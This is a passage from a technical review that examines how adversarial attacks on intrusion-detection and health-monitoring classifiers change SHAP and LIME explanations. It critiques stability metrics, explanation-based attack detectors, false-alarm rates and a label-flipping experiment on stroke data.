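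$$\bar D(\varepsilon)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{E}\big[|\phi_i(x_{\text{adv}})-\phi_i(x)|\big],\qquad \mathrm{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

A higher ESI is supposed to mean more stable explanations. The main ESI results use 256 test records, ten attack sizes (including zero), TreeSHAP and the ZOO attack. Rajhans and Khawarey then recomputed the index under Square Attack:

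| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, no attack | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square | ESI, ZOO | ESI, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 | 0.287 | 0.230 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 | 0.068 | 0.155 |
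| NF-ToN-IoT | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 | 0.214 | about 0.105 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 | 0.159 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 | 0.140 | 0.093 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.176 |

On the phishing data, ZOO barely lowered XGBoost's accuracy, yet the model's ESI was only 0.111. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to change predictions can still mislead an analyst who relies on the explanations.

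The changes were uneven across features. On NF-ToN-IoT, they were concentrated in the byte and packet counts, and the protocol fields changed less. Under ZOO, XGBoost had a lower ESI than the forest on all four datasets. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest this is because boosting sums many small corrections while a forest averages its trees, but they have not tested this.

They also retrained the models on data that included records altered by Square Attack. XGBoost's RI on the phishing data rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under that attack, while the forest's fell slightly. They report retraining's effect on accuracy but not on the stability of the explanations.

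### What ESI leaves out

Because ESI divides by $\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})$, it measures only the shape of the curve, as four invented examples show:

| How the average attribution change grows | Largest change | ESI |
|---|---|---|
| In a straight line from zero | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| In a straight line from zero | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Jumps at the smallest attack size, then stays level | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Stays at zero until size 0.20, then rises in a straight line | 1.0 | 0.83 |

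The model in the third row has almost constant explanations and the worst score. If the attributions never changed, ESI would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

XGBoost's ESI of 0.111 on the phishing data shows that most of the change appeared at small attack sizes. The change itself may have been small, so the ESI alone can't establish that the attack seriously disturbed the explanations.

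In Tolay's test, slight random noise typically replaced one of XGBoost's top five features but barely changed the prediction. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity between SHAP attributions before and after an attack fell under FGSM attacks and fell further under PGD attacks. The attributions could shift substantially even when the model's ROC-AUC stayed within a few percentage points of its original value.

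With ten attack sizes, a rising curve can't score below about 0.056, because the calculation joins neighboring points with straight lines and the first point is zero. XGBoost scored 0.056 on HIKARI-2021 under ZOO, so its attributions had changed about as much at the smallest non-zero attack size as at the largest.

The smallest size, 0.033 standard deviations, may be large for some records. If packet counts have a standard deviation of 600, as in the first section's example, it amounts to 20 packets. That could move the login from 23 packets to 43, crossing every split between those values.

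Rajhans and Khawarey call XGBoost's higher stability score on HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack an artifact (0.176, against 0.093 for the forest). XGBoost's average change per feature was between 0.063 and 0.101, roughly ten times the forest's 0.008 to 0.010. XGBoost scored better because its change grew more gradually. At the first non-zero attack size, its change had reached 63% of its maximum, while the forest's had reached 86%.

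The tenfold difference isn't a fair comparison either, because XGBoost's attributions were in log-odds and the forest's were in probabilities. Over 83 features, XGBoost's lower figure adds up to 5.2 in log-odds, and the forest's adds up to 0.66 in probability. If all of XGBoost's changes had the same sign, they could move a prediction from 0.93 to 0.07, a change of 0.86 in probability. The two models' explanations may therefore have changed by similar amounts, and explaining both models in probabilities would show whether they did.

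The results also vary from run to run. Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the comparison with five random seeds, which changed the training data, the models and the test records:

| Dataset | Forest's ESI minus XGBoost's (mean ± standard deviation) | Seeds in which the forest scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.125 ± 0.087 | 4 of 5 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.067 ± 0.015 | 5 of 5 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.064 ± 0.068 | 4 of 5 |
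| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.025 ± 0.082 | 3 of 5 |

The difference is consistent only on UNSW-NB15, and Rajhans and Khawarey call the NF-ToN-IoT result inconclusive. The gap in XGBoost's RI between ZOO and Square Attack varied much less, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035 on every dataset.

The average change in a common unit, together with the top-k overlap, would be more useful than ESI for measuring how far an attack shifts explanations. It would also help to separate records whose label changed from the rest, and to compare the attack with random noise of the same size.

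### SHAP and LIME under DeepFool

Munilla and Khammas (2026), in *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared LIME with KernelSHAP on three datasets of Internet of Things traffic. They trained four classifiers, namely a random forest and three kinds of neural network. DeepFool needs gradients, so they report its success only for the neural networks. For 100 records per dataset, they measured how many of the top ten features each method kept after the attack:

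| Dataset (number of features) | Overlap expected by chance | SHAP's top-10 overlap | LIME's top-10 overlap | Predictions that DeepFool changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT (63) | 0.16 | 0.799 | 0.851 | 84–86% |
| N-BaIoT (115) | 0.09 | 0.319 | 0.431 | 80–99% |
| BoT-IoT (19) | 0.53 | 0.450 | 0.851 | 99–100% |

LIME kept more of its top features on all three datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. Munilla and Khammas interpret this as greater robustness, but it may be a side effect of LIME's settings. If they used the default quartile ranges, DeepFool's small changes would have left most features in the same range. LIME would then have given nearly the same explanation before and after the attack, even though the model's prediction changed.

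SHAP's result on BoT-IoT is strange because it is below chance. One possible cause is that the software explains whichever class the model predicts. When an adversarial input changes the prediction, a feature that supported the old class may count against the new one. Ranking features by signed attributions would then move it from the top of the list to the bottom. Explaining the same class both times and ranking by absolute values would avoid this.

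LIME has the same average overlap and confidence interval on Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT, which suggests a copying error. Munilla and Khammas say that label changes were infrequent in the Edge-IIoT overlap test, but they also report that DeepFool changed at least 84% of predictions on that dataset. They do not report the overlap between repeated runs on unaltered records, so some of the change on N-BaIoT could be sampling noise.

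SHAP did better on what they call completeness. They apply a fraction $\alpha$ of DeepFool's change to each record and check whether any of the $k$ features that ranked highest before the attack is among the altered ones:

$$\mathrm{COMP}_k(\alpha)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[F_k(x_i)\cap P_\alpha(x_i)\neq\varnothing\big]$$

where $F_k(x_i)$ is the set of top features and $P_\alpha(x_i)$ the set of altered ones. SHAP's lists included an altered feature more often than LIME's on every dataset, especially as $\alpha$ grew.

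This is a weak test, because one shared feature is enough for a perfect score. If an attack alters five of BoT-IoT's 19 features, ten features chosen at random will include at least one of them 99% of the time. The score also doesn't show whether the explanation includes the features that mattered most to the attack.

In a third test, Munilla and Khammas added a meaningless feature to the data before training. After the attack, LIME gave this feature a prominent place on all three datasets, while SHAP kept more of the original top features. However, a network can learn to rely on a meaningless feature, in which case a faithful explanation would rank it highly. We would need to know how much the model used the feature to count the result as LIME's error.

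### Attacks on health-monitoring inputs

Comparable evidence for health monitoring is very limited. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how LIME or SHAP attributions change when someone attacks an ECG, wearable or vital-sign model. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, a 2026 review, notes that few cardiovascular studies test their models against adversarial inputs at all.

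Some researchers attack the models but don't measure the explanations. Wiedeman and Wang used PGD and smoother, more realistic input changes to attack ECG classifiers on two public datasets. They measured accuracy and whether groups of networks became uncertain when they were wrong.

*A Blockchain-Enabled Federated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Secure Wearable Biosensor-Based Health Monitoring* reports that FGSM barely affected a model that combines vital signs with clinical text. But the labels were synthetic and closely followed threshold patterns, so the paper warns against assuming the model would be as robust in real clinics.

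Other studies examine explanations without an attacker. *Signal or noise* compares 12 attribution methods on 873,710 ECG heartbeats. Its four experiments test whether the methods agree with each other, whether each is self-consistent, whether they depend on the model's weights, and whether they find important features. *FaultXAI* (2026), a conference talk, examines how explanations of ECG classifiers change when researchers inject faults, which resemble a broken sensor more than a deliberate attack. Lotto, Vascon and Roli (2026), in *Evaluating the robustness of explainable AI in medical image recognition*, test both natural and adversarial corruption, but on medical images.

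*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) compares SHAP values for attacked and unaltered patient records in an intensive-care dataset. It grades attacks partly by the share of altered records that have at least one anomalous SHAP value. How much an explanation shifts therefore depends partly on the attack, and a careful attacker could choose one that causes little change.

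*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on ECGs, using three other explanation methods. PGD gave 95% of the ECG records the label the attacker wanted, compared with 9% for random noise within the same limit. Yet with one method, the explanations matched a reference pattern about equally well in both cases (0.639 and 0.636, where 1 is a perfect match), and the differences were similarly small with the other two. This suggests that a large difference in predictions need not come with a large difference in explanations. It doesn't prove that the attack and the noise had the same effect, because two explanations can match the reference equally well and still differ from each other.

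Vital signs also allow a simpler attack that needs no algorithm. If malware changes a patient's heart rate from 112 to 85 before it reaches the linear ward alarm described earlier, the heart-rate attribution falls from 0.32 to 0.05. A patient whose heart rate really is 85 gets the same attribution, so the explanation does not show that the reading is false.

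## Detecting attacks from shifts in explanations

If attacks change attributions, software could monitor the attributions and raise an alarm when they look unusual. Researchers have built several such detectors, mostly for network traffic, and some detect more than 99% of adversarial inputs in tests. These detectors look for altered inputs to an unaltered model. A detector has to compare each explanation with a reference to tell whether it is unusual, and the choice of reference determines whether the detector can work outside the laboratory.

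### From image signatures to profiles of normal traffic

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) applied the idea to image recognition in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*. They used SHAP to explain two image classifiers, treating the neurons of a late layer as the features instead of the pixels. An image's "signature" listed how much each neuron contributed to each of ten possible labels, which gave 640 numbers per image for a set of small color photographs and 1,280 for a set of handwritten digits. When PGD altered a picture of a car so that the classifier labeled it a cat, the signature mixed parts of the usual car and cat patterns.

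Fidel and colleagues trained a neural network to tell the signatures of normal images from those of adversarial ones. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.97 on both image sets, and it did about as well on kinds of attack left out of the training data. They left the problem of attackers who adapt to the detector to future work. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) applied a similar method to 10,000 pairs of photographs, and simple classifiers picked out the altered ones with high accuracy. Both detectors needed many adversarial images for training.

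*Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems Using Explainable AI* (2021) applied the idea to network traffic with LIME. Its system stores explanations of normal records and uses them to analyze the explanations of new ones. *When Explanations Help Attackers*, by Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, also describes a 2022 system by Barnard and colleagues that learns an intrusion detector's usual SHAP values to separate known kinds of attack from unknown ones. An unusual explanation can therefore come from a new attack that nobody has disguised.

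### A clean version or a stored profile

Suppose an attacker adds ten packets to the remote login from the first section. A defender could detect this by comparing the flow's explanation either with that of the same login without the extra packets or with a stored profile, which summarizes the explanations of many earlier flows.

Researchers can make the first comparison because they created the altered flow and still have the original. In deployment, only the altered flow reaches the detector, so the operator has no clean version to explain. If the operator had one, comparing the two records directly would show which values had changed, and SHAP would be unnecessary.

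Only detectors that compare explanations with a stored profile can run in deployment, and their task is harder. If malware lowers a patient's heart rate from 112 to 85, as in the earlier example, this comparison would not reveal the change because the new attribution is normal for a ward patient.

### SHAP fingerprints of network flows

The detector by Sharma and colleagues uses a stored profile. They trained a neural network to classify flows from CICIoT2023 as benign or malicious, then built a second network to check its explanations. The detector works as follows:

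1. DeepExplainer computes an attribution for each of the flow's 39 features. This list of numbers is the flow's fingerprint.
2. An autoencoder compresses the fingerprint into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild it. Its training data contains only fingerprints of clean flows, meaning flows that no adversarial algorithm has altered.
3. The detector adds up the squared differences between the original and rebuilt fingerprints. This sum is the reconstruction error.
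4. If the error is above a threshold, the detector flags the flow as adversarial.

In symbols, where $A$ is the autoencoder and $\tau$ the threshold, the detector flags flow $x$ if

$$s(x)=\lVert \phi(x)-A(\phi(x))\rVert_2^2>\tau$$

For example, suppose that in clean traffic the attributions for incoming packets and incoming bytes are always nearly equal. The autoencoder can then store only their average. It rebuilds a clean fingerprint of 0.30 and 0.28 as 0.29 and 0.29, with a total squared error of 0.0002. It rebuilds an altered flow's attributions of 0.40 and 0.04 as 0.22 and 0.22, with an error of 0.065. The detector can therefore respond to an unusual combination of attributions even when neither is unusual on its own.

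Sharma and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02, based on the 99th percentile of the errors on clean validation data. They tested the detector on 10,000 clean flows and 10,000 adversarial flows from each of three attacks, and compared it with a model that they call adversarially trained:

| Result | SHAP fingerprint detector | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM flows missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD flows missed | 0 | 790 |
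| DeepFool flows missed | 96 | 3,351 |
| Clean flows flagged | 45 | 265 |

A threshold at exactly the 99th percentile would flag about 100 of 10,000 clean flows. The detector flagged 45, possibly because the researchers rounded the threshold up. Larger changes are usually easier to detect, but the researchers do not report how large the attacks' changes were.

A more serious problem is that Sharma and colleagues define the fingerprints only for flows whose true label is malicious. Elsewhere they refer simply to clean samples, so it is unclear whether the 10,000 clean test flows included any benign traffic. If they did not, the 45 false alarms do not measure how often the detector would flag harmless flows.

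The detection rates would also be much less impressive if the test contained only malicious flows. In such a test, a rule that flags everything the classifier labels benign would catch every successful evasion, and would raise false alarms only for clean attacks that the classifier missed. On a real network, the same rule would flag almost all traffic. The fingerprint detector could have learned a similar rule, because the sum of the attributions falls when an attack changes the classifier's output from "malicious" to "benign".

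An operator couldn't solve this by running the detector only on malicious flows, because the true labels are unknown in deployment and the classifier labels successful evasions as benign.

The table showing how the attacks changed the explanations also contains an error. The average attributions for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, to the last printed digit. The two attacks alter flows in different ways, so one column is almost certainly a copy of the other. The detector missed different numbers of FGSM and DeepFool flows, so the error may be confined to this table. But we can't tell, for example, which of the two attacks moved the time between packets from 33rd place to second.

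### A range check on a 5G test network

*Robust Intrusion Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Güvenç Paltun, Fuladi and El Malki, 2025) proposes a simpler profile. Its intrusion detector uses only five features to identify signaling storms, in which a malicious phone overwhelms a base station with connection messages. In the test network, the phone sent about 132 messages per second and blocked the station in about 157 milliseconds.

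For each feature $j$, the system stores the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its SHAP values on the training data. A new record counts as normal only if every attribution stays within the range

$$\mu_j-\lambda\sigma_j\;\le\;\phi_j(x)\;\le\;\mu_j+\lambda\sigma_j$$

Güvenç Paltun and colleagues give $\lambda=2$ as an example, which covers about 95% of values if they follow a bell curve. But a clean record has to pass the check for every feature. If the features were independent, about 21% of clean records would fail at least one check with five features, and about 84% would with the 39 features in Sharma and colleagues' data. The description of the experiment also mentions a smoothed distribution and a distance threshold, so the reported results may come from a somewhat different rule.

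They tested the system against the basic iterative method, a repeated version of FGSM. The published accuracy, precision and recall fit a test with 45 adversarial and 144 clean records, which gives these counts:

| Source of the attributions | Adversarial records detected | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 45 of 45 | 14 of 144 |
| LIME | 30 of 45 | 17 of 144 |
| Permutation importance | 21 of 45 | 12 of 144 |

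Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when someone shuffles one feature's values. SHAP did best, but it still flagged about 10% of clean records. LIME may have done worse because its attributions vary between runs, which widens the range that counts as normal, but the experiment did not test this.

The clean records may not represent ordinary phone traffic either, because Güvenç Paltun and colleagues describe a setup with one malicious device and no benign ones. They also want the system to relabel flagged records without human involvement. In this test, 14 of its 59 alarms were false, so about a quarter of those changes would have been mistakes.

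### Would the original features work as well?

If the model, background data and random seed stay the same, SHAP attributions depend only on the record, so they can't contain any information about the record that isn't already in it. They may still make an attack easier to detect by emphasizing the features the model relies on.

A linear model doesn't offer even this advantage if the detector puts all attributions on a common scale, as many do. Dividing each attribution by its standard deviation cancels the feature's weight:

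$$\frac{\phi_i}{\operatorname{sd}(\phi_i)}=\frac{w_i\,(x_i-\mathrm{E}[x_i])}{|w_i|\,\operatorname{sd}(x_i)}=\pm\,\frac{x_i-\mathrm{E}[x_i]}{\operatorname{sd}(x_i)}$$

Apart from the sign, the result is the original feature on the same common scale. Features with zero weight drop out, which could reduce noise but would also hide any changes to them. A neural network's attributions depend on combinations of features, so they could be more useful. To find out, researchers would have to train the same autoencoder twice, once on the attributions and once on the original features of the same flows.

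Sharma and colleagues describe their comparison model in one place as trained on FGSM examples, and in another as an autoencoder trained only on clean data and its attributions. Its poor results could have many causes besides the lack of SHAP fingerprints, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the fingerprints help detect attacks.

Some of Sharma and colleagues' attacks may also have been easy to detect from the flows alone. Under PGD, Telnet (an old remote-login protocol) rose from 37th to 10th among the features, and IRC (a chat protocol) rose from 38th to 20th. They describe no step that keeps altered flows valid. Without one, PGD could give a flow small positive or negative values for protocols it doesn't use, and a simple check on those values would reveal the attack.

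The most direct evidence comes from Watson and Al Moubayed's *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, which studied two neural networks that make predictions from health records. One predicted deaths from intensive-care records in MIMIC-III, and the other predicted high blood pressure from records in the Henan-Renmin dataset. The attack, designed for health records, changes few entries and avoids those where an expert would easily notice a change. It lowered the first model's accuracy from 81% to 43% and the second's from 73% to 44%.

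Watson and Al Moubayed trained autoencoders on the SHAP values of genuine records, much as Sharma and colleagues did later. For comparison, they used a kernel density detector, which needs no explanations. It estimates how common the activity in the model's last hidden layer is among the training records. The accuracy of the detectors was:

| Detector | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on SHAP values | 65% | 53% |
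| Variational autoencoder on SHAP values | 66% | 53% |
| Kernel density, no explanations | 67% | 67% |
| Neural network trained on SHAP values of genuine and attacked records | 77% | 81% |

A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder that learns a probability distribution for the compressed data. Both autoencoders did slightly worse than the detector without explanations on MIMIC-III and much worse on Henan-Renmin. If half of the test records were genuine, 53% is little better than guessing. The neural network did better, but it was trained on examples of the same attack.

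A hospital can't count on having examples of the attack it will face. On chest X-rays, detectors trained on the SHAP values of attacked images were 99% to 100% accurate against the attack they were trained on, but only 46% to 65% accurate against a different one. The variational autoencoder was 85% to 88% accurate whichever attack was used, so stored profiles can work well for some data. Watson and Al Moubayed suggest that health records are harder because the attack on them changes the SHAP values less.

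The autoencoders' mistakes on X-rays were also unevenly distributed. Images of patients with an enlarged heart made up 29% of the dataset but 40% of the misclassified images, and the detectors were more likely to flag them as adversarial. A hospital would need to check for this, because false alarms could delay the diagnosis of patients who are ill.

Network detectors can also score very highly without using explanations. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) proposes two detectors that look for inconsistencies in the time between packets. They scored at least 0.99 on precision, recall and the share of clean traffic they did not flag. The autoencoder in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) has to reconstruct a traffic record from only part of it, which makes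 it harder to fool. Neither experiment used the same attacks and data as Sharma and colleagues, so we can't rank the methods. But a score of 0.99 for a SHAP-based detector is weak evidence that SHAP was necessary, and computing the explanations takes extra time.

Explanations may be more useful for finding which features an attacker changed. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a guarantee for classifiers that choose a label by vote among predictions made from many random subsets of the features. An attacker can change only the predictions from subsets that contain an altered feature, so altered features must contribute to any change in the label. The method uses this to calculate a minimum number of altered features that must appear among the most important ones. The guarantee assumes that the attacker changes no more than a set number of features, whereas FGSM changes almost all of them. It also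 doesn't show whether anyone has altered the record.

### Detectors that need the clean version

Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, compared explanations before and after an attack. They trained two neural networks, an LSTM and a similar but simpler GRU, to classify traffic as normal or as one of nine kinds of attack. Each input contained five consecutive flows. Both networks were 96% accurate on clean data. The FGSM attack reduced accuracy to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU.

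For each pair of clean and altered inputs, Maseno and colleagues computed the top-k overlap and the average absolute change in attribution, which they call drift. A simple rule flagged the input if the drift was high or the overlap was low. They also trained a second detector, a logistic regression that combined six measures of change. The ROC-AUC of each was:

| Test | Detector | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
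| 100 pairs, KernelSHAP | Learned | 0.884 | 0.871 |
| 100 pairs, KernelSHAP | Rule | 0.815 | 0.752 |
| 2,000 pairs, GradientExplainer | Rule | 0.705 | 0.732 |

The learned detector has the highest scores, but they come from only 100 pairs, and Maseno and colleagues do not describe a separate test set for it or report its results on the larger sample. The fairest comparison across the two samples is between the two rows for the rule, which did worse on 2,000 pairs. The different explanation method may account for part of that drop. KernelSHAP used only 100 feature subsets per explanation, far below the automatic setting of more than 2,000, so its attributions may have been noisy.

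In the small test, Maseno and colleagues applied FGSM to all 100 inputs. They labeled an input adversarial if the attack changed the model's prediction and normal otherwise. Because the test included no untampered inputs, its scores measure only how well the detectors distinguished successful attacks from failed ones.

Anyone who has both versions can answer that question perfectly by running the model on each and comparing the predictions. The explanations are an indirect way to get the same information. Because SHAP values add up to the output, the drift also has to be at least as large as the change in the output divided by the number of values:

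$$D(x)\ge\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{F}$$

Here $D(x)$ is the drift between the clean input $x$ and its altered version $x'$, and $F$ is the number of values in the input. A large change in the prediction therefore forces some drift, which provides part of the detector's signal.

The larger test probably used the same labels. Its published figures are consistent with 738 adversarial inputs out of 2,000 for the LSTM (37%) and 945 for the GRU (47%), almost exactly the shares of predictions that FGSM changed in the full test set. If the labels were the same, the rule missed more than a quarter of the changed predictions and flagged about one in seven of the unchanged ones, even with access to the clean version of each input.

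Maseno and colleagues describe drift as a useful additional signal that doesn't completely separate inputs whose label changed from those that kept their label. In their charts, some inputs that kept their label had more drift than those whose label changed. This agrees with the earlier finding that explanations and predictions don't always change together.

The detector in Khidr's student project, *Detecting Adversarial Manipulation in Intrusion Detection Systems through Explainable AI Attribution Drift*, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.998 to 1.000 on attacks that left all 500 predictions unchanged. But this detector also compares each record with its clean version, so almost any alteration stands out from the negligible drift between two clean explanations.

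### Few alarms are real when attacks are rare

Sharma and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and adversarial flows, so more than 99% of their detector's alarms were correct. As with the intrusion detector in the first section, that share would be far lower on a real network, where adversarial flows are likely to be rare.

Suppose that 100 of a million flows are adversarial. A detector that finds 99% of them and has a false positive rate of 0.45%, as in Sharma and colleagues' test, raises 99 true alarms. It also flags 0.45% of the other 999,900 flows, which is about 4,500 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

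$$\frac{99}{99+4{,}500}\approx 0.02$$

An analyst would have to check about 46 alarms to find one adversarial flow. At five minutes per alarm, checking the full set of alarms would take more than 380 hours.

The same calculation for other false positive rates gives:

| Share of adversarial flows detected | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
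| 100% | 9.7% (the 5G range check) | 100 | about 97,200 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1% (a threshold at the 99th percentile) | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.45% | 99 | about 4,500 | 2% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |

Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even if the detector found all 100 adversarial flows, the share of real alarms would still be about 2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. A test with 10,000 clean flows is too small to confirm this rate, because a detector that meets the target would raise only one false alarm on average. Even with no false alarms, researchers would need about 30,000 independent clean flows to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

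ROC-AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. Researchers should therefore also report the false positive rate on a large sample of ordinary traffic, including harmless flows that are unusual.

In a hospital, the detector's false alarms would add to the many that staff already receive. A ward with 20 patients and one record per patient per minute produces 28,800 records a day. At a false positive rate of 0.45%, the detector would raise about 130 false alarms a day even with no attacks.

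Operators could reduce the number of false alarms by waiting for several alarms from the same source before responding. If false alarms were independent, a sender of ten harmless flows would trigger three or more only about once in 100,000 cases. They probably aren't independent, because a device whose normal traffic looks unusual can trigger the detector repeatedly, and so can a patient whose vital signs are unusual for the ward. This rule would also miss an attacker who needs only one successful flow.

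## Does a shift show that the model is compromised?

Detectors like the one by Sharma and colleagues look for altered inputs, but a shift in explanations can also seem to show that the model itself is compromised. Imam (2024), in *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems*, suggests that hospitals treat a sudden change in the features that indicate a disease as a sign of an attack. Using shifts to find compromised models assumes both that a shift is enough to infer compromise and that compromise always produces a shift. A monitor based on them will raise false alarms if shifts have other common causes, and it will miss a compromised model that can keep its usual explanations.

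An attribution can shift because of a change in the record, the model, the background data, the explainer's settings or, for methods that sample, the random seed. An adversarial input changes only the record. In the earlier examples, new background data and new LIME seeds shifted attributions without any change to the record or the model. Data drift and routine retraining are harder to rule out, because they affect almost any system that stays in use for long.

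### Shifts with no attacker

Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to monitor a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. They trained boosted trees on the first year of a dataset of 147,000 procedures and simulated three years of use. They applied SHAP to the model's error on each procedure instead of its prediction, so a positive attribution means a feature increased the error. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a software bug. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the attributions for room 6 clearly changed when it began.

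The same plots revealed two problems that nobody had planted. Attributions for general anesthesia spiked during a temporary fault in the hospital's electronic record system. The feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, reduced the model's error at first but later increased it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long one treatment for the condition took. The model was intact in all three cases. This kind of monitoring also requires the true outcomes, which a hospital soon has for procedure times, but a network operator may never learn whether a flow was malicious.

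Explaining predictions instead of errors avoids this requirement. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (2021), Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to predict which emergency patients at Southampton General Hospital would need admission. They left the model unchanged and tracked its SHAP values week by week into the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the admission rate rose, they converted each SHAP value into a share of the patient's total.

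Respiration rate, mode of arrival and the detailed triage category became more important, while the general complaint and the number of existing conditions became less important. Fewer people were walking in with minor injuries, and staff recorded vital signs more often. The record system had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put the specific symptoms in the triage category. The model's ROC-AUC fell only from 0.856 to 0.826, with no measurable drop in the first few weeks.

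Respiration rate had also become more important in December 2019, possibly because of the flu season. A monitor that treated such shifts as signs of compromise could therefore raise an alarm every winter. Hospitals have little evidence about how much drift to expect. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* notes that researchers have seldom examined how the inputs to these admission models change over time.

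Duckworth and colleagues also point out that if a model's performance falls while its SHAP values stay the same, the relationship between the features and the outcome has probably changed. For example, doctors may start to admit patients they would previously have sent home. Stable explanations therefore do not show that a security classifier's predictions are still good.

Network traffic drifts too. In *E2D2* (2026), Nugraha and Bauschert monitored the explanations of intrusion detectors that learn only from benign traffic. They used gradient-based attributions instead of LIME or SHAP. Their system summarizes the attributions of 500 flows at a time, compares the summary with a benign reference and raises an alarm if the difference is large. The results for its default settings, averaged over five datasets, were:

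| Simulated change | Share of changed windows detected | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change in benign traffic, as after an equipment upgrade | 0.889 | 0.909 |
| Sudden change in benign traffic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Real attacks replace 30% of the traffic | 0.933 | 0.851 |
| Existing attacks change their behavior | 0.707 | 0.773 |

The system detected sudden benign changes most reliably, and none of the tests used an altered detector. An alarm therefore shows that something has changed, but not that an attacker is responsible. Even with the best settings and a filter for isolated alarms, the system raised 29.6 false alarms per 100 drift-free windows. A method that examined the traffic directly, without using explanations, raised 25.1 and had a slightly higher F1 score (0.868 against 0.848).

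Nugraha and Bauschert argue that the explanations help analysts by identifying the features behind each alarm. For the sudden benign change, the system flagged two features on average, but the researchers had altered five. The Jaccard overlap would have been about 0.40 if every flagged feature were correct, but it was 0.22. An analyst who relied on the flagged features would sometimes have investigated the wrong one.

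According to research described in *Delta-Audit* (2025), changes in explanations can be a more sensitive sign of changed behavior than changes in inputs or outputs. This sensitivity helps an operator who wants to know about any change, but it does not help identify the cause.

### Flipped labels in stroke data

Imam's experiment is a rare test of explanations on a poisoned health model. It uses a public dataset of 5,110 patients, about 250 of whom had had a stroke. Imam trained a random forest, a support vector machine and logistic regression to identify the stroke patients from features such as age, body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and type of work. The explanations had shown that age was the most important feature, so the simulated attacker relabeled 25 two-year-olds as stroke patients. The results were:

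| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, accuracy | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Random forest, share of stroke labels found | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Support vector machine, accuracy | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Support vector machine, share of stroke labels found | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Logistic regression, accuracy | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression, share of stroke labels found | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| SHAP's top two features | Age, BMI | Age, gender |
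| LIME's top two features, as Imam reports them | Gender, BMI | Gender, work type |
| ELI5's top two features | Age, BMI | Age, work type |

Imam concludes that label flipping can affect a model's explanations even when its accuracy hardly changes. However, the forest's accuracy is a poor measure of the damage because 95% of the test records are negative, so a program that never predicted a stroke would have been 95% accurate, better than the forest.

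Some of the false labels also seem to have entered the test set. The number of positive test records rose from 173 to 190, so about 17 of the 25 false labels were probably used for testing and only about eight for training. That would make the scores after the attack misleading, because the forest would get credit for predicting strokes in the relabeled two-year-olds. It found about ten more positives than before, and some of these may have been false labels. A fair test would have kept the original labels in the test set.

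The changes in the explanations are also hard to interpret. Imam's LIME tables list the patient's feature values, such as an age of 61, instead of the attributions, so a reader can't check the ranking or the size of the change. The ELI5 tables contain positive and negative weights and a constant term, which suggests they describe the logistic regression rather than the forest.

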